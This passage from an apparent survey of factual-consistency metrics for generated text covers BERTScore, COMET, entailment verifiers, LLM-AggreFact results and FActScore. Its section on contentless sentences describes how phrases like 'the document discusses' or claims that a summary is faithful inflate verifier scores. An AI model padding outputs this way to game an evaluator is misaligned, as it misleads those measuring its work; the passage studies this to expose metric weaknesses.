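PARENT gives "Sales in the South grew from €200,000 to €210,000" credit for the region and both amounts, assuming the program can match 200 in the table to €200,000 in the text. It gives the flawed report's €220,000 no credit, so it would detect the copying mistake. But it looks up words without checking how they relate. "Sales in the South fell from €210,000 to €200,000" would therefore score almost as well as the true sentence, as would the false claim that the North had the largest rise.

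### BERTScore: matching words by meaning

BERTScore gives credit for words with similar meanings. It first splits both texts into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model such as BERT then turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers that depends on the token and on the words around it. The cosine similarity of two vectors is

$$\cos(\mathbf{x}, \mathbf{y}) = \frac{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{y}}{\|\mathbf{x}\|\,\|\mathbf{y}\|}$$

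and is 1 when they point in the same direction. BERTScore matches each token in the reference x to the most similar token in the generated text y and averages the similarities to get recall. Precision works the other way round:

$$R = \frac{1}{|x|}\sum_{x_i \in x}\max_{y_j \in y}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j) \qquad P = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{y_j \in y}\max_{x_i \in x}\cos(\mathbf{x}_i,\mathbf{y}_j)$$

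An F1 score combines precision and recall. An optional weighting makes rare words count for more, an idea also used in CIDEr, a metric for image captions.

The averaging explains much of what BERTScore misses. For example, a program might write "rose" instead of "fell" when the reference is "The West fell from €160,000 to €90,000". Opposites tend to have similar vectors because they occur in similar contexts. If the similarity of "fell" and "rose" is 0.9 (a made-up but plausible figure) and the other six words match perfectly, recall is 6.9/7, or 0.986. In general, one wrong word among n lowers recall by (1 − s)/n, where s is its similarity to the right one. For ROUGE-1, s is always 0, so recall in this example would be 0.86.

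Even unrelated sentences often get high scores, so Zhang and colleagues offer a rescaled version, (R − b)/(1 − b), where b is the average score of a million random sentence pairs. If b were 0.85, the 0.986 would become about 0.9. Rescaling makes scores easier to read but doesn't change which text ranks higher.

A reversed statement should score slightly lower under BERTScore. All its words still appear in the original, so the score would drop only because moving a word changes its context and therefore its vector. Zhang and colleagues found that BERTScore performed better than older metrics on PAWS, a set of sentence pairs that share most of their words but often differ in meaning.

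BERTScore generally agreed with human ratings of translations from 2018 better than BLEU did. For German to English, with 16 systems, the system-level Pearson correlation was 0.999 for BERTScore's F1 and 0.971 for BLEU. For Turkish to English, BLEU had the higher correlation, at 0.657 compared with 0.499, but that comparison had only five systems.

The choice between BERTScore's precision, recall and F1 also matters. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2022) took human summaries of 100 news articles, damaged them in various ways and checked whether each metric's average score fell. BERTScore's precision and F1 failed when the researchers cut summaries short, as did ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Precision measures only how well the remaining words match the reference, so removing a sentence does not lower it. BERTScore's recall passed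 that test but failed when the "summary" was a copy of the article, which contains a match for nearly everything in the reference.

### BLEURT and COMET: learning from human ratings

BERTScore uses a language model without training it further, whereas BLEURT and COMET train one to predict human ratings of translations. BLEURT compares the translation with a reference, and COMET also uses the original sentence. COMET turns the translation, the reference and the original into one vector each, combines the vectors and feeds the result to a final layer that outputs a score. Some versions of COMET were trained on overall quality ratings and others on errors marked by experts.

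Training can teach a metric which differences people care about, whereas BERTScore's formula is fixed. But ratings are expensive, and a metric trained on one kind of text may do badly on another. A trained metric can also learn only about errors that appear in its training data. If few of the rated translations contain a wrong number, training will do little to make the metric sensitive to numbers. The final score also doesn't show which words caused it, whereas anyone can trace a BLEU score back to the matching words.

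### Numbers

Translation researchers noticed in 2022 that metrics had trouble with numbers. *DEMETR* (Karpinska, Raj and colleagues, 2022) describes a perturbation test that uses 1,000 translations into English from ten languages. The researchers made 35 kinds of edit, from deleting a full stop to replacing a name, and counted how often each metric scored the original translation above the edited one. BLEU did so 79% of the time, ROUGE-2 67%, COMET 95%, and BLEURT and BERTScore both 98%.

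These figures make the newer metrics look safe, but they ignore how far a score falls. Karpinska and colleagues therefore compared each drop with the drop for an empty translation:

$$z = \frac{S(t) - S(t')}{S(t) - S(\text{empty})}$$

where S is the metric's score, t the original translation and t′ the damaged one. For BERTScore, z averaged 0.044 for a wrong number and 0.33 for putting the whole sentence in lower case. So changing the year a consulate opened from 1979 to 1997, one of their examples, is the kind of error that costs about a seventh as much as losing the capital letters.

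A tiny drop in score is enough to rank two texts that are otherwise identical, but real candidates also differ in wording, which can easily outweigh a wrong number. Amrhein and Sennrich (2022), in *Identifying Weaknesses in Machine Translation Metrics Through Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, showed this with COMET. They generated 100 translations of each sentence, between English and German, and used a metric to pick the one most similar on average to the rest. With BLEU, 4.4% of the numbers in the chosen translations were wrong. With COMET, it was 7.2% for a version trained on overall ratings and 16.6% for one trained on marked errors. In one case, the translation picked using COMET had a musician leaving a band in 1980, although the source had 1970 and most of the 100 candidates were right.

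They also edited good translations directly and scored them against two human references. Altering a number lowered COMET's score by 0.068 on average, while altering an ordinary noun in the same way lowered it by 0.360. BLEU and a version of chrF were more sensitive to changes in numbers than in nouns. Amrhein and Sennrich then retrained COMET with about 61,000 extra examples containing wrong numbers or names, each with a lowered rating. This helped, but translations chosen using the retrained metric still had more mismatched numbers than those chosen using BLEU. They suspect that the underlying language model represents different numbers with very similar vectors, which later training can't easily undo.

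The COMET versions in that study date from 2020 and 2021, but BERTScore is still common in financial research, where a wrong figure can change the whole meaning of a sentence. *FinNuE* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests BERTScore on sentences from company filings, financial news and social media. Its opening example compares three sentences: "Revenue increased by 3.56%", "Revenue increased by 4%" and "Revenue increased by 40%". BERTScore gives the last two a higher similarity (0.9764) than the first two (0.9639), even though 4% is much closer to 3.56% than to 40%.

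For the full test, Huang and colleagues altered one number at a time and left the rest of the sentence alone. Some changes were random increases or decreases, and others followed rules, such as adding a decimal place, shifting a date or turning 1,000 into 10,000. They then checked whether BERTScore gave the variant with the number nearest the original a higher score than the one with the farthest, and whether it ranked all the variants of a sentence in order of distance. They also took two different sentences, paired each with an altered copy, and checked whether the pair with the smaller change scored higher.

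| Test | Random changes | Rule-based edits |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest variant above farthest (accuracy) | 92% | 83% |
| Order of all variants (Kendall's tau-b) | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Pairs from different sentences (accuracy) | 67% | 48% |

Guessing would score about 50% on the first and last tests. FinBERT, a model with extra training on financial documents, was within two percentage points of ordinary BERT on both.

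Huang and colleagues identify two causes, tokenisation and greedy matching. BERT's tokeniser splits "3.56" into "3", "." and "56" but keeps "4" and "40" whole, so the model never handles 3.56 as a single quantity. Greedy matching then pairs each token with the most similar token in the other sentence. The "4" in one sentence matches the "40" in the other, and their vectors are close even though one number is ten times the other. Several tokens can also match the same one. When BERTScore compares 3.56% with 4%, the decimal point can match the full stop at the end of the sentence, and "3" and "56" may both match "4". The lower score for that pair probably reflects its extra tokens more than the size of the numbers.

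The 48% needs some care, though, because the third test is partly unfair. It measures a change by the plain difference between two numbers, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as a bigger change than going from 1 to 5. It also ignores units: 15% and 15 million both have the value 15. One of the edits rewrites 110 million as 0.11 billion, which is the same amount but would count as a large change. A metric that understood numbers perfectly would fail some of these comparisons. The first test is fairer, since both variants come from the same sentence, and there BERTScore still gets 17% of the rule-based cases wrong. (Researchers have since run similar tests on verifiers built from language models.)

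BERTScore would therefore barely change if the sales report gave the South's figure as €220,000 instead of €210,000, although a person checking the report would look at that figure first.

### When simple overlap is enough

Word overlap does much better on short factual answers. *CUS-QA* (Libovický, Helcl and colleagues, 2025) collects questions that are easy for people in Czechia, Slovakia or Ukraine but hard for outsiders, such as which town is home to the carmaker Tatra. Five language models answered the text questions, and two native speakers judged each answer against a reference. At system level, the average Pearson correlation with these judgements was 0.88 for BLEU, 0.92 for ROUGE-L and 0.86 for BERTScore.

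Libovický and colleagues attribute this to the number of names in the answers. A reference in Czech or Slovak averages about 20 characters and is usually just the name of a person or place. There are few other ways to write "Kopřivnice", so an answer without that word is probably wrong. When the reference is this short, a wrong name also lowers the score by half or more, whereas in a long text it would barely change the score. Embeddings have less of this advantage, perhaps because the vectors for two Czech towns are similar.

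The systems were also easy to rank. On Czech questions, the best model answered 59% correctly and the worst 23%, whereas new summarisers typically improve on old ones by only half a ROUGE point. The correlations are also rough, because each comparison included only five systems. The Spearman coefficients were lower, at 0.73 for BLEU and 0.83 for ROUGE-L.

Agreement was much weaker for individual answers. ROUGE-L's correlation with human judgements of correctness was 0.48 and chrF's was 0.59, compared with 0.79 for an LLM judge, Llama 3.3 70B. ROUGE-L's correlation was only 0.15 for answers in Ukrainian, probably because common ROUGE software discards letters outside the Latin alphabet. Without those answers, its average would be 0.54. Agreement was also weaker on questions about photographs, where BLEU's system-level Pearson correlation fell to 0.58 and BERTScore's to −0.11, while the LLM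 judge's stayed at 0.99.

An overlap score is also hard to interpret by itself. The model that answered 59% of the Czech questions correctly had a BLEU score of 4.7 out of 100, presumably because it replied in sentences where the reference was a name. Such a score is only useful for comparing systems on the same questions, and even then a system that gives short answers has an advantage over an equally accurate one that gives long answers.

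Unlike more sophisticated metrics, overlap metrics don't give a text a high score for claiming to be good. He et al. tested UniEval, which scores a summary using a language model's answers to yes-or-no questions about it. When they replaced the summaries with a line saying that the summary was coherent, consistent and relevant, UniEval's overall score rose from 0.864 to 0.905, while ROUGE-L fell from 0.286 to 0.126. ROUGE-L can therefore serve as a quick check for this kind of cheating.

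Crude similarity measures are good enough for ranking systems that clearly differ, on questions whose answers are short and have one usual wording. Reports and summaries rarely meet these conditions. The basketball stories that Thomson and Reiter annotated had about 20 errors in 300 words. If each error were a single wrong word, correcting all of them would raise ROUGE-1 against a reference of the same length by at most 0.07. Choosing different synonyms could lower the score by that much.

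## Testing whether a source document supports a statement

Many metrics skip the reference and instead use a verifier to estimate whether the source supports each sentence of the generated text.

### Entailment

A passage entails a statement if a careful reader who accepts the passage would also accept the statement. "Sales in the East rose from €80,000 to €120,000" entails "Sales in the East rose". It contradicts "Sales in the East fell", and it neither entails nor contradicts "The East has a new manager". Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of telling these cases apart. Models learn it from labelled sentence pairs, such as those in MNLI.

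Unlike similarity, entailment has a direction. The sentence with the two figures entails the vaguer one, but the vaguer one does not entail it. A good entailment test would also detect a reversed statement, which word overlap largely misses.

Many verifiers give only two verdicts, "supported" and "not supported", so they don't distinguish statements the source contradicts from those it doesn't address. Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) do this in *ThinknCheck* because they consider outright contradiction rare in such checks, but it was not rare in Google's AI Overviews.

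### From passages to a score

Some verifiers can process only a few hundred words at a time. For longer sources, the usual method has four steps:

1. Cut the source into passages.
2. Run the verifier on every pairing of a sentence from the text with a passage from the source, to get a score between 0 and 1.
3. Keep the highest score for each sentence, since one supporting passage is enough.
4. Average these scores over the sentences.

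For a text with sentences $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and a source with passages $d_1, \dots, d_n$, this gives

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \max_{1 \le k \le n} M(s_j, d_k)$$

where M is the verifier's score for one sentence and one passage.

Suppose the accounts department had described its sales in three paragraphs instead of a table, and a program wrote three sentences about them. The scores below are invented, but a verifier might produce similar ones.

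| Generated sentence | Paragraph on the North | Paragraph on the South | Paragraph on the East and West | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales in the North rose to €150,000 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 |
| Sales in the South rose to €220,000 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| Sales rose in three of the four regions | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The text scores 0.38. The second sentence's low score is right, but the third sentence is true and fails only because no single paragraph covers all four regions. Taking the maximum can also hide a contradiction. If a document gives a figure on page 2 and corrects it on page 9, a text that repeats the old figure will still get a high score.

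The simplest way to divide a source into passages is to split it into blocks of equal length. Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025), in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, instead turned every sentence into a vector and searched for the K source sentences most similar to the one under test. They added w neighbouring sentences on either side of each match, then ran the verifier on the resulting snippets.

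The final average is lenient, since one false sentence in ten lowers it by only a tenth. A stricter rule accepts a text only if every sentence passes, but then a single false alarm rejects the whole text. If a verifier wrongly rejects 5% of supported sentences, independently of each other, it will reject about 40% of faithful ten-sentence texts (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

### SummaC, AlignScore and MiniCheck

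SummaC (2022) applies an existing NLI model to pairs of sentences, one from the source and one from the summary. SummaC-ZS combines the scores by a fixed rule like the one above, while SummaC-Conv uses a small trained layer. Both work poorly when the evidence for a summary sentence is spread over several source sentences, because the NLI model receives only one source sentence at a time.

AlignScore, from 2023, compares each sentence with longer passages. Its developers trained it on NLI, question answering and other tasks so that it would work on more kinds of text. MiniCheck, from 2024, is a family of small models trained on synthetic examples of supported and unsupported claims. The largest, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B (MiniCheck-7B from here on), accepts about 32,000 tokens, so it can check a statement against most documents whole, without splitting them into passages and taking the highest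 score.

### Asking questions about the text

In QAGS (2020), one model writes questions about the summary, and another answers each question twice, once from the summary and once from the source. The metric then compares the two answers. For the sentence about the South, a question might be "How much did the South sell in 2025?" The answer is €220,000 from the summary and €210,000 from the source, so the two don't match. QuestEval (2021) also writes questions about the source and checks whether the summary answers them, to measure how much of the source the summary covers.

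This method can show which detail is wrong, but each step can fail. If the only question is "Which region's sales rose to €220,000?", both answers may be "the South", and the wrong amount goes unnoticed. Comparing the answers also brings back the problem of wording, since "€210,000" and "210 thousand euros" are the same amount written differently.

Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested QuestEval on unfaithful summaries and on versions that people had minimally corrected. The corrections did not meaningfully raise QuestEval's scores. They also cite earlier findings that question-based metrics fail to locate errors and can do worse than simple baselines.

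### LLM-AggreFact and the standings in late 2026

The main public benchmark for verifiers is LLM-AggreFact, which combines 11 collections of claims, each with a document and a human label for whether the document supports it. The claims come from news summaries, summaries of meetings and interviews, Wikipedia, and answers by chatbots and search engines. A verifier's overall score is the plain average of its balanced accuracy on the 11 collections, where guessing gives 50%. The test set has 29,320 claims overall, but some collections are small. AggreFact-CNN, which consists of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims.

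Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, list the six highest published averages as of 15 November 2026, alongside a result for their own system.

| System | Average of 11 | AggreFact-CNN | ExpertQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GauntletScore | 79.5 | 76.5 | 60.0 |
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 60.4 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 59.0 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 60.6 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
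| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 60.2 |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 60.1 |

The six published systems are decision models, which return a probability for a closed question instead of writing text. GauntletScore, which is sold by a company that Hobbs and Hinson own, sends questions about each part of a claim to up to three models from different companies. It counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. GauntletScore's 95% confidence interval is 78.5 to 80.5, so the order of the top few systems is weak evidence of which is best.

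MiniCheck-7B had one of the highest averages in 2024, at 77.4%, and the best average has risen by only about two points since. Scores have not improved on ExpertQA, a collection of answers to questions from specialists, where MiniCheck-7B and GPT-4-turbo scored about 60% on the development set. Weak verifiers may be only part of the explanation. Seo and colleagues found many wrong or ambiguous labels in fact-checking benchmarks, and human raters sometimes have information that the verifier does not.

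In AggreFact-CNN, a whole summary of about three sentences counts as a single claim, and verifiers tend to approve a summary with one wrong detail. One of the decision models inside GauntletScore, used alone, approved 97% of the faithful summaries but caught only 21 of the 57 unfaithful ones, while the full GauntletScore system caught 33. Most of the extra errors were single details, such as a wrong quantity or two sides being swapped. Part of the gain came from checking one sentence at a time, which is a simple way of splitting a text into claims.

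Small models can do well on the benchmark too. Rao and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model to reason briefly in writing before giving its verdict. It scored 78.1%, compared with 77.4% for the much larger MiniCheck-7B, though its training examples came from LLM-AggreFact's own development set, which probably helped. The same model without the reasoning step scored only 57.5%. It scored 21.7% on a set of scientific claims, far below chance, which suggests that a fault in its training or output format may explain some of the gap. Neither MiniCheck-7B nor the reasoning model did much better than chance on claims that required arithmetic.

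A good average score also doesn't guarantee good results on new material. *PremiseCheck* (2026) describes a system that looks for factual errors in peer reviews of scientific papers, with Jev as its verifier. Its area under the ROC curve (the probability that a metric ranks a random error above a random correct comment) was 63.0%. Replacing Jev with MiniCheck-7B lowered this to 54.0%, where random guessing would give 50%, although the two models are less than two points apart on LLM-AggreFact. The comparison is not quite fair to MiniCheck, which can't accept the questions that the system gives Jev.

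### Verifiers with the same score that flag different claims

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) examined details that an average score on LLM-AggreFact hides. They ran five verifiers on its development set: GPT-4-turbo, GPT-3.5-turbo, MiniCheck-7B and two smaller MiniCheck models built on Flan-T5 and RoBERTa. They split one collection, RAGTruth, into its four parts, which made 14 collections in all.

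MiniCheck-7B averaged 77.4% and GPT-4-turbo 76.2%. (With RAGTruth's four parts counted separately, the order flips, at 76.7% and 76.9%.) To see whether the two flagged the same claims, Godbole and Jia divided the number of claims that both had flagged by the number that at least one had:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

where A and B are the sets of claims that each verifier called unsupported. This was below 50% on five of the 14 collections and below 65% on nine. If two verifiers flag equally many claims, an overlap of 50% means that a third of each one's flags are missing from the other's list. A developer who studies a program's errors could therefore come to different conclusions depending on which verifier found them.

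The verifiers also differed in their balance of missed errors and false alarms. On ExpertQA, GPT-4-turbo approved 68% of the supported claims and caught 53% of the unsupported ones, while MiniCheck-7B approved 53% and caught 67%. Both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%.

These differences greatly affect estimates of how often a program makes mistakes. The following figures are for one of six systems that summarised interviews.

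| | Human labels | GPT-4-turbo | MiniCheck-7B | MiniCheck-RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported sentences | 19.2% | 6.3% | 15.7% | 31.4% |
| Summaries with at least one | 49.0% | 19.2% | 40.4% | 78.8% |

GPT-4-turbo and MiniCheck-RoBERTa had almost the same balanced accuracy on these interviews (68.5% and 68.8%), but a developer would think the system was nearly finished based on GPT-4-turbo's results and that it needed a lot of work based on MiniCheck-RoBERTa's.

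A verifier can overestimate the share of unsupported claims for one system and underestimate it for another. Suppose it catches 70% of unsupported claims and wrongly flags 10% of supported ones. If 5% of one system's claims are unsupported, the verifier will flag 13% of them, mostly false alarms. If 40% of another system's claims are unsupported, it will flag 34%, so the measured gap between the two systems will be 21 points instead of 35.

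Using a verifier can also widen the measured gap between systems, because its false alarm rate varies with how a system writes. In one part of RAGTruth, where systems answered search queries from web passages, people found 1.9% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims unsupported and 3.6% of Llama 2 70B's. With MiniCheck-7B as the verifier, the rates were 8.0% and 26.2%.

On the eight collections with at least six systems, Godbole and Jia tested every pair of systems for a statistically significant difference, first using the human labels and then using each verifier. GPT-4-turbo got 26% of pairs wrong and MiniCheck-7B 20%. In every error, the difference was significant by the verifier or by the human labels but not both, so neither verifier ever rated a significantly worse system as significantly better. Many of the systems were similar and the samples were small, so these percentages depend heavily on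 which pairs reached significance.

The models in this study are all out of date, but the trade-offs remain. Hobbs and Hinson found that one of their decision models approved 90% of supported claims and rejected 68% of unsupported ones in a sample of 2,992 test claims. A general-purpose frontier model got 80% of each right, so the two differed by only one point in balanced accuracy. Hobbs and Hinson also cite a 2026 experiment on 495 claims in which a decision model and a frontier model were about equally accurate but made different errors.

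### Adjusting a verifier to estimate error rates

Godbole and Jia tried to correct the estimates with a few human labels. They used MiniCheck-7B on RAGTruth, which has claims from six systems. They calibrated it on the labelled claims from one system, estimated the error rates of the other five, and repeated this with each system in turn. The table shows the average gap between the estimated and true error rates, in percentage points.

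| Kind of text | No adjustment | Adjusted counts | Threshold set to match the error rate | Threshold set for balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN/Daily Mail summaries | 3.9 | 15.3 | 1.9 | 14.8 |
| Recent news summaries | 3.0 | 10.5 | 2.3 | 10.2 |
| Answers to search queries | 14.4 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 20.2 |
| Descriptions of businesses | 15.4 | 26.9 | 6.0 | 19.3 |

A verifier normally approves a claim if its score is at least 0.5. Adjusting this threshold until the calibration system's estimated error rate matched its true rate improved the error estimates on all four kinds of text. Choosing the threshold with the best balanced accuracy, the measure the leaderboard uses, made them worse on all four. This is probably because balanced accuracy gives the few unsupported claims as much weight as the many supported ones, so it can favour a threshold that catches a few more errors but raises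 many false alarms.

The "adjusted counts" method keeps the threshold unchanged and corrects the estimate using the verifier's known rates of hits and false alarms. It works badly if the system used for calibration makes few mistakes. On the CNN/Daily Mail summaries, only 0.8% of GPT-3.5-turbo's claims were unsupported, too few to measure the hit rate, and calibrating on it led to an average error of 65.6 points. Calibrating on Llama 2 13B, with 9.6% unsupported claims, led to an average error of 1.8 points. The method therefore needs labelled claims from a system that makes plenty of mistakes.

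### Copied wording and scattered evidence

Verifiers still depend on word overlap, although they are meant to go beyond it. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by the share of their two-word sequences that appear in the document. In summaries and long answers, the verifiers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the most overlap. They also tended to reject supported claims with little overlap, which penalises paraphrasing.

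Ramprasad and Wallace found the same dependence in another way. They trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as shared words, shared names and the length of the summary relative to its source. They called a summary "easy" if the classifier was confident and correct, and "hard" if it was confident and wrong. They then tested QuestEval, SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck and a prompt for GPT-4o-mini. Every metric did worse on the hard summaries than on the easy ones. QuestEval and SummaC-Conv also did much worse on summaries of medium difficulty, where the newer metrics declined less.

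Part of this drop was inevitable, because a metric that uses word overlap even a little will do worse on examples selected because overlap misleads. Hard examples may also include more wrong labels. But a metric that ignored surface features should not have dropped so consistently. Newer training methods can also produce models that rely on overlap. When Rao and colleagues trained their small model by rewarding correct verdicts instead of showing it worked examples, it often approved claims because they reused the document's phrases.

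Splitting a document into blocks can also cause errors when the evidence for a claim is scattered across it. Godbole and Jia ran MiniCheck-7B on documents of more than 500 words, once with the whole document and once with blocks of 500 tokens. On claims from Wikipedia, splitting the document reduced the share of supported claims classified as supported from 84% to 63%, while the share of unsupported claims classified as unsupported rose only from 87% to 91%.

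To find the claims most at risk, they measured how much overlap a claim loses when a program cuts up its document:

$$\text{R2-diff} = P(d, c) - \max_k P(d^{(k)}, c)$$

Here P is the share of the claim's two-word sequences that appear in a text, c is the claim, d is the whole document and $d^{(k)}$ is one block. If P is higher for the whole document than for every block, no single block contains all the matching sequences. For such claims, splitting the document into blocks changed the verdict from supported to unsupported more than 10% of the time on eight of 11 collections, and from unsupported to supported less than 5% of the time on all 11. This comparison takes little compute and can pick out claims for a person to check.

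Retrieved snippets have the same weakness. Mujahid and colleagues scored human-written summaries of judgments by the European Court of Human Rights. The judgments averaged nearly 11,000 tokens. The summaries' average AlignScore was 0.36 when each snippet was a single sentence, 0.52 with one neighbouring sentence on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck-7B gave them 0.53 with one neighbour on each side and 0.84 with the whole judgment. There were no human labels for faithfulness, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate, but AlignScore figures aren't comparable unless the snippets were the same size.

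### Edits that should not change the score

A perturbation test can also check that a metric ignores harmless changes. Mujahid and colleagues had GPT-4o edit human-written summaries of legal judgments, science fiction stories and computer science papers in seven ways, all meant to preserve their faithfulness:

- paraphrasing
- simplifying complex sentences
- replacing words with synonyms
- using a smaller vocabulary
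- making the text more concise
- rewriting statements with logically equivalent negations
- adding an unrelated sentence from the source.

They then scored the summaries before and after with six metrics. Scores changed most on the legal summaries, and the table gives the averages for five of the metrics. The sixth, BARTScore, measures the probability a language model assigns to the summary given the source, and its scores were close to zero on the other two datasets. The table omits synonyms and a smaller vocabulary because they changed the five metrics' averages by at most 0.04.

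| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | More concise | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |

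Paraphrasing lowered AlignScore by 0.14 and SummaC-Conv by 0.12, more than many real errors would. MiniCheck-7B's scores hardly changed after most edits, perhaps partly because it received the whole document while the others received only snippets.

Many of the negated summaries were probably false, so the lower scores from UniEval and MiniCheck-7B in the last column may not be the serious failure that Mujahid and colleagues consider them. Using an NLI model to compare the edited sentences with the original summaries, they found contradictions in 54% to 68% of the negated sentences and in at most about 5% of the others. They argue that a sentence can seem contradictory by itself while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. But in the example they print, the edit turns a statement that certain programs learn from observations into a statement that they do not. If many edits were like that,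 the scores should have fallen, as they did with UniEval and MiniCheck-7B, and the metrics whose scores hardly changed were wrong. On the science fiction summaries, AlignScore's average rose after negation, from 0.18 to 0.20.

Ramprasad and Wallace had earlier made similar edits to shorter summaries and compared them with genuine corrections. Adding an irrelevant sentence from the source raised most of the metrics' scores at least as much as fixing the error did. Averaging over sentences makes this almost inevitable. A summary whose two sentences score 0.9 and 0.1 has an average of 0.5, and adding a copied sentence that scores 1.0 raises it to 0.67. The new score correctly measures the share of supported sentences, but using it to judge whether the summary will mislead someone is worse than having no score, because the false sentence is still there.

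### Raising a score with sentences that have no content

Besides copied sentences, Ramprasad and Wallace tested text that contained no information. They built the fragment "the document discusses" from word pairs that were common in high-scoring summaries. They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agreed with the document.

These phrases scored more than 0.2 higher than the real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck when used in place of a summary. Adding them to the end of a summary raised its score by 0.1 to 0.15, about as much as correcting a factual error. For several metrics, this gain was larger than the difference in score between summaries by large models such as GPT-4 and summaries by much smaller ones. A developer could raise a model's leaderboard ranking by adding one meaningless sentence to every output.

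In one of the more extreme examples, AlignScore gave 0.33 to a sentence about the British release date of the PlayStation 4. Adding the assertion raised the score to 0.76, enough to turn a rejection into an approval. In another, adding "The document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for a false claim about water from 0.005 to 0.49, which a verifier with a threshold of 0.5 would still reject. Yes-or-no verdicts therefore give some protection against this trick, as does checking each sentence separately. These metrics date from 2021 to 2024, and newer verifiers may be less vulnerable.

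The added phrases barely changed the scores from the GPT-4o-mini prompt, but the model evidently drew on what it had learned in training as well as on the document. Ramprasad and Wallace gave it Wikipedia-based documents, some of them altered to support a false claim. A faithful summary of an altered document repeats the false claim, and a summary that states the truth is unfaithful. GPT-4o-mini scored the unfaithful summary higher in 3.1% of cases with altered documents, compared with only 0.2% with unaltered ones. Drawing on training is a particular risk with fiction, disputed claims and facts that have changed since the model was trained.

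## Splitting a long text into claims and counting the supported ones

A verifier gives one verdict per statement, but a sentence can be partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that sentences in biographies written by ChatGPT contained 4.4 pieces of information on average. In 40% of the sentences, Wikipedia supported some pieces but not others. Many metrics for long texts therefore split a text into claims, verify each one and report the share that are supported.

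### The steps, and the sales report scored by hand

The usual pipeline has five steps:

1. A language model splits the text into claims, which many papers call atomic facts.
2. It rewrites each claim to make sense alone, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
3. A search program looks for evidence in the source, in Wikipedia or on the web.
4. A verifier decides whether the evidence supports the claim.
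5. The metric combines the verdicts into a score.

The flawed sales report splits into seven claims:

| Claim | Does the table support it? |
|---|---|
| The table covers four regions | Yes |
| Total sales in 2025 were €590,000 | No |
| Sales in the North were €120,000 in 2024 | Yes |
| Sales in the North were €150,000 in 2025 | Yes |
| The North had the largest rise | No |
| Sales in the South were €200,000 in 2024 | Yes |
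| Sales in the South were €220,000 in 2025 | No |

Four of the seven pass, so the score is 0.57. Judging whole sentences would give 0.25, because only the first sentence is entirely right. The missing West doesn't affect either score. (A verifier that is weak at arithmetic might also approve the total or the comparison.)

### FActScore

FActScore is the simplest metric of this kind. For a text y with the set of claims $A_y$, and a knowledge source C, it is

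$$f(y) = \frac{1}{|A_y|}\sum_{a \in A_y} \mathbb{1}[a \text{ is supported by } C]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a supported claim and 0 for any other. A system's FActScore is the average of f over all the prompts it answers, so refusing to answer costs nothing.

Min and colleagues say the formula assumes that nobody could dispute whether C supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that C does not contradict itself. They tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the source, because these roughly fit the assumptions. The sales report fits less well, since the total matters more than the remark about four regions but the formula counts them equally.

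Their validation is dated because it used systems from 2022 and 2023. InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search engine with a language model, wrote biographies of 183 people, and freelance fact-checkers labelled the claims. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 96% of the claims for InstructGPT, 90% for ChatGPT and 88% for Perplexity. The human scores were 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for Perplexity.

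Min and colleagues then compared automatic versions with these labels. The table shows the two best, both of which retrieved passages from Wikipedia. One used a small LLaMA model plus a second test of how likely the claim's words were, and the other used ChatGPT.

| Verifier | Result | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Gap from the human score (points) | 1.4 | 0.4 | 9.9 |
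| LLaMA | F1 for finding unsupported claims | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |
| ChatGPT | Gap from the human score (points) | 5.1 | 6.8 | 0.8 |
| ChatGPT | F1 for finding unsupported claims | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

ChatGPT judged individual claims more accurately than LLaMA for all three systems, but its overall score was further off for two of them. It mostly erred by approving unsupported claims, which raised the score, while LLaMA's errors in the two directions largely cancelled out. The paper's error rate of under 2% depends on picking the better version for each system, and someone testing a new system wouldn't know which version that was.

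FActScore also counts irrelevant claims against the text. Annotators could mark a claim as irrelevant if it was off the subject or merely elaborated on something false. Excluding these claims would have raised Perplexity's human score from 71.5% to about 85%.

### SAFE and a target number of facts

A program can get a perfect FActScore by writing very little. If the sales report stopped after "The table covers four regions", it would score 1.0.

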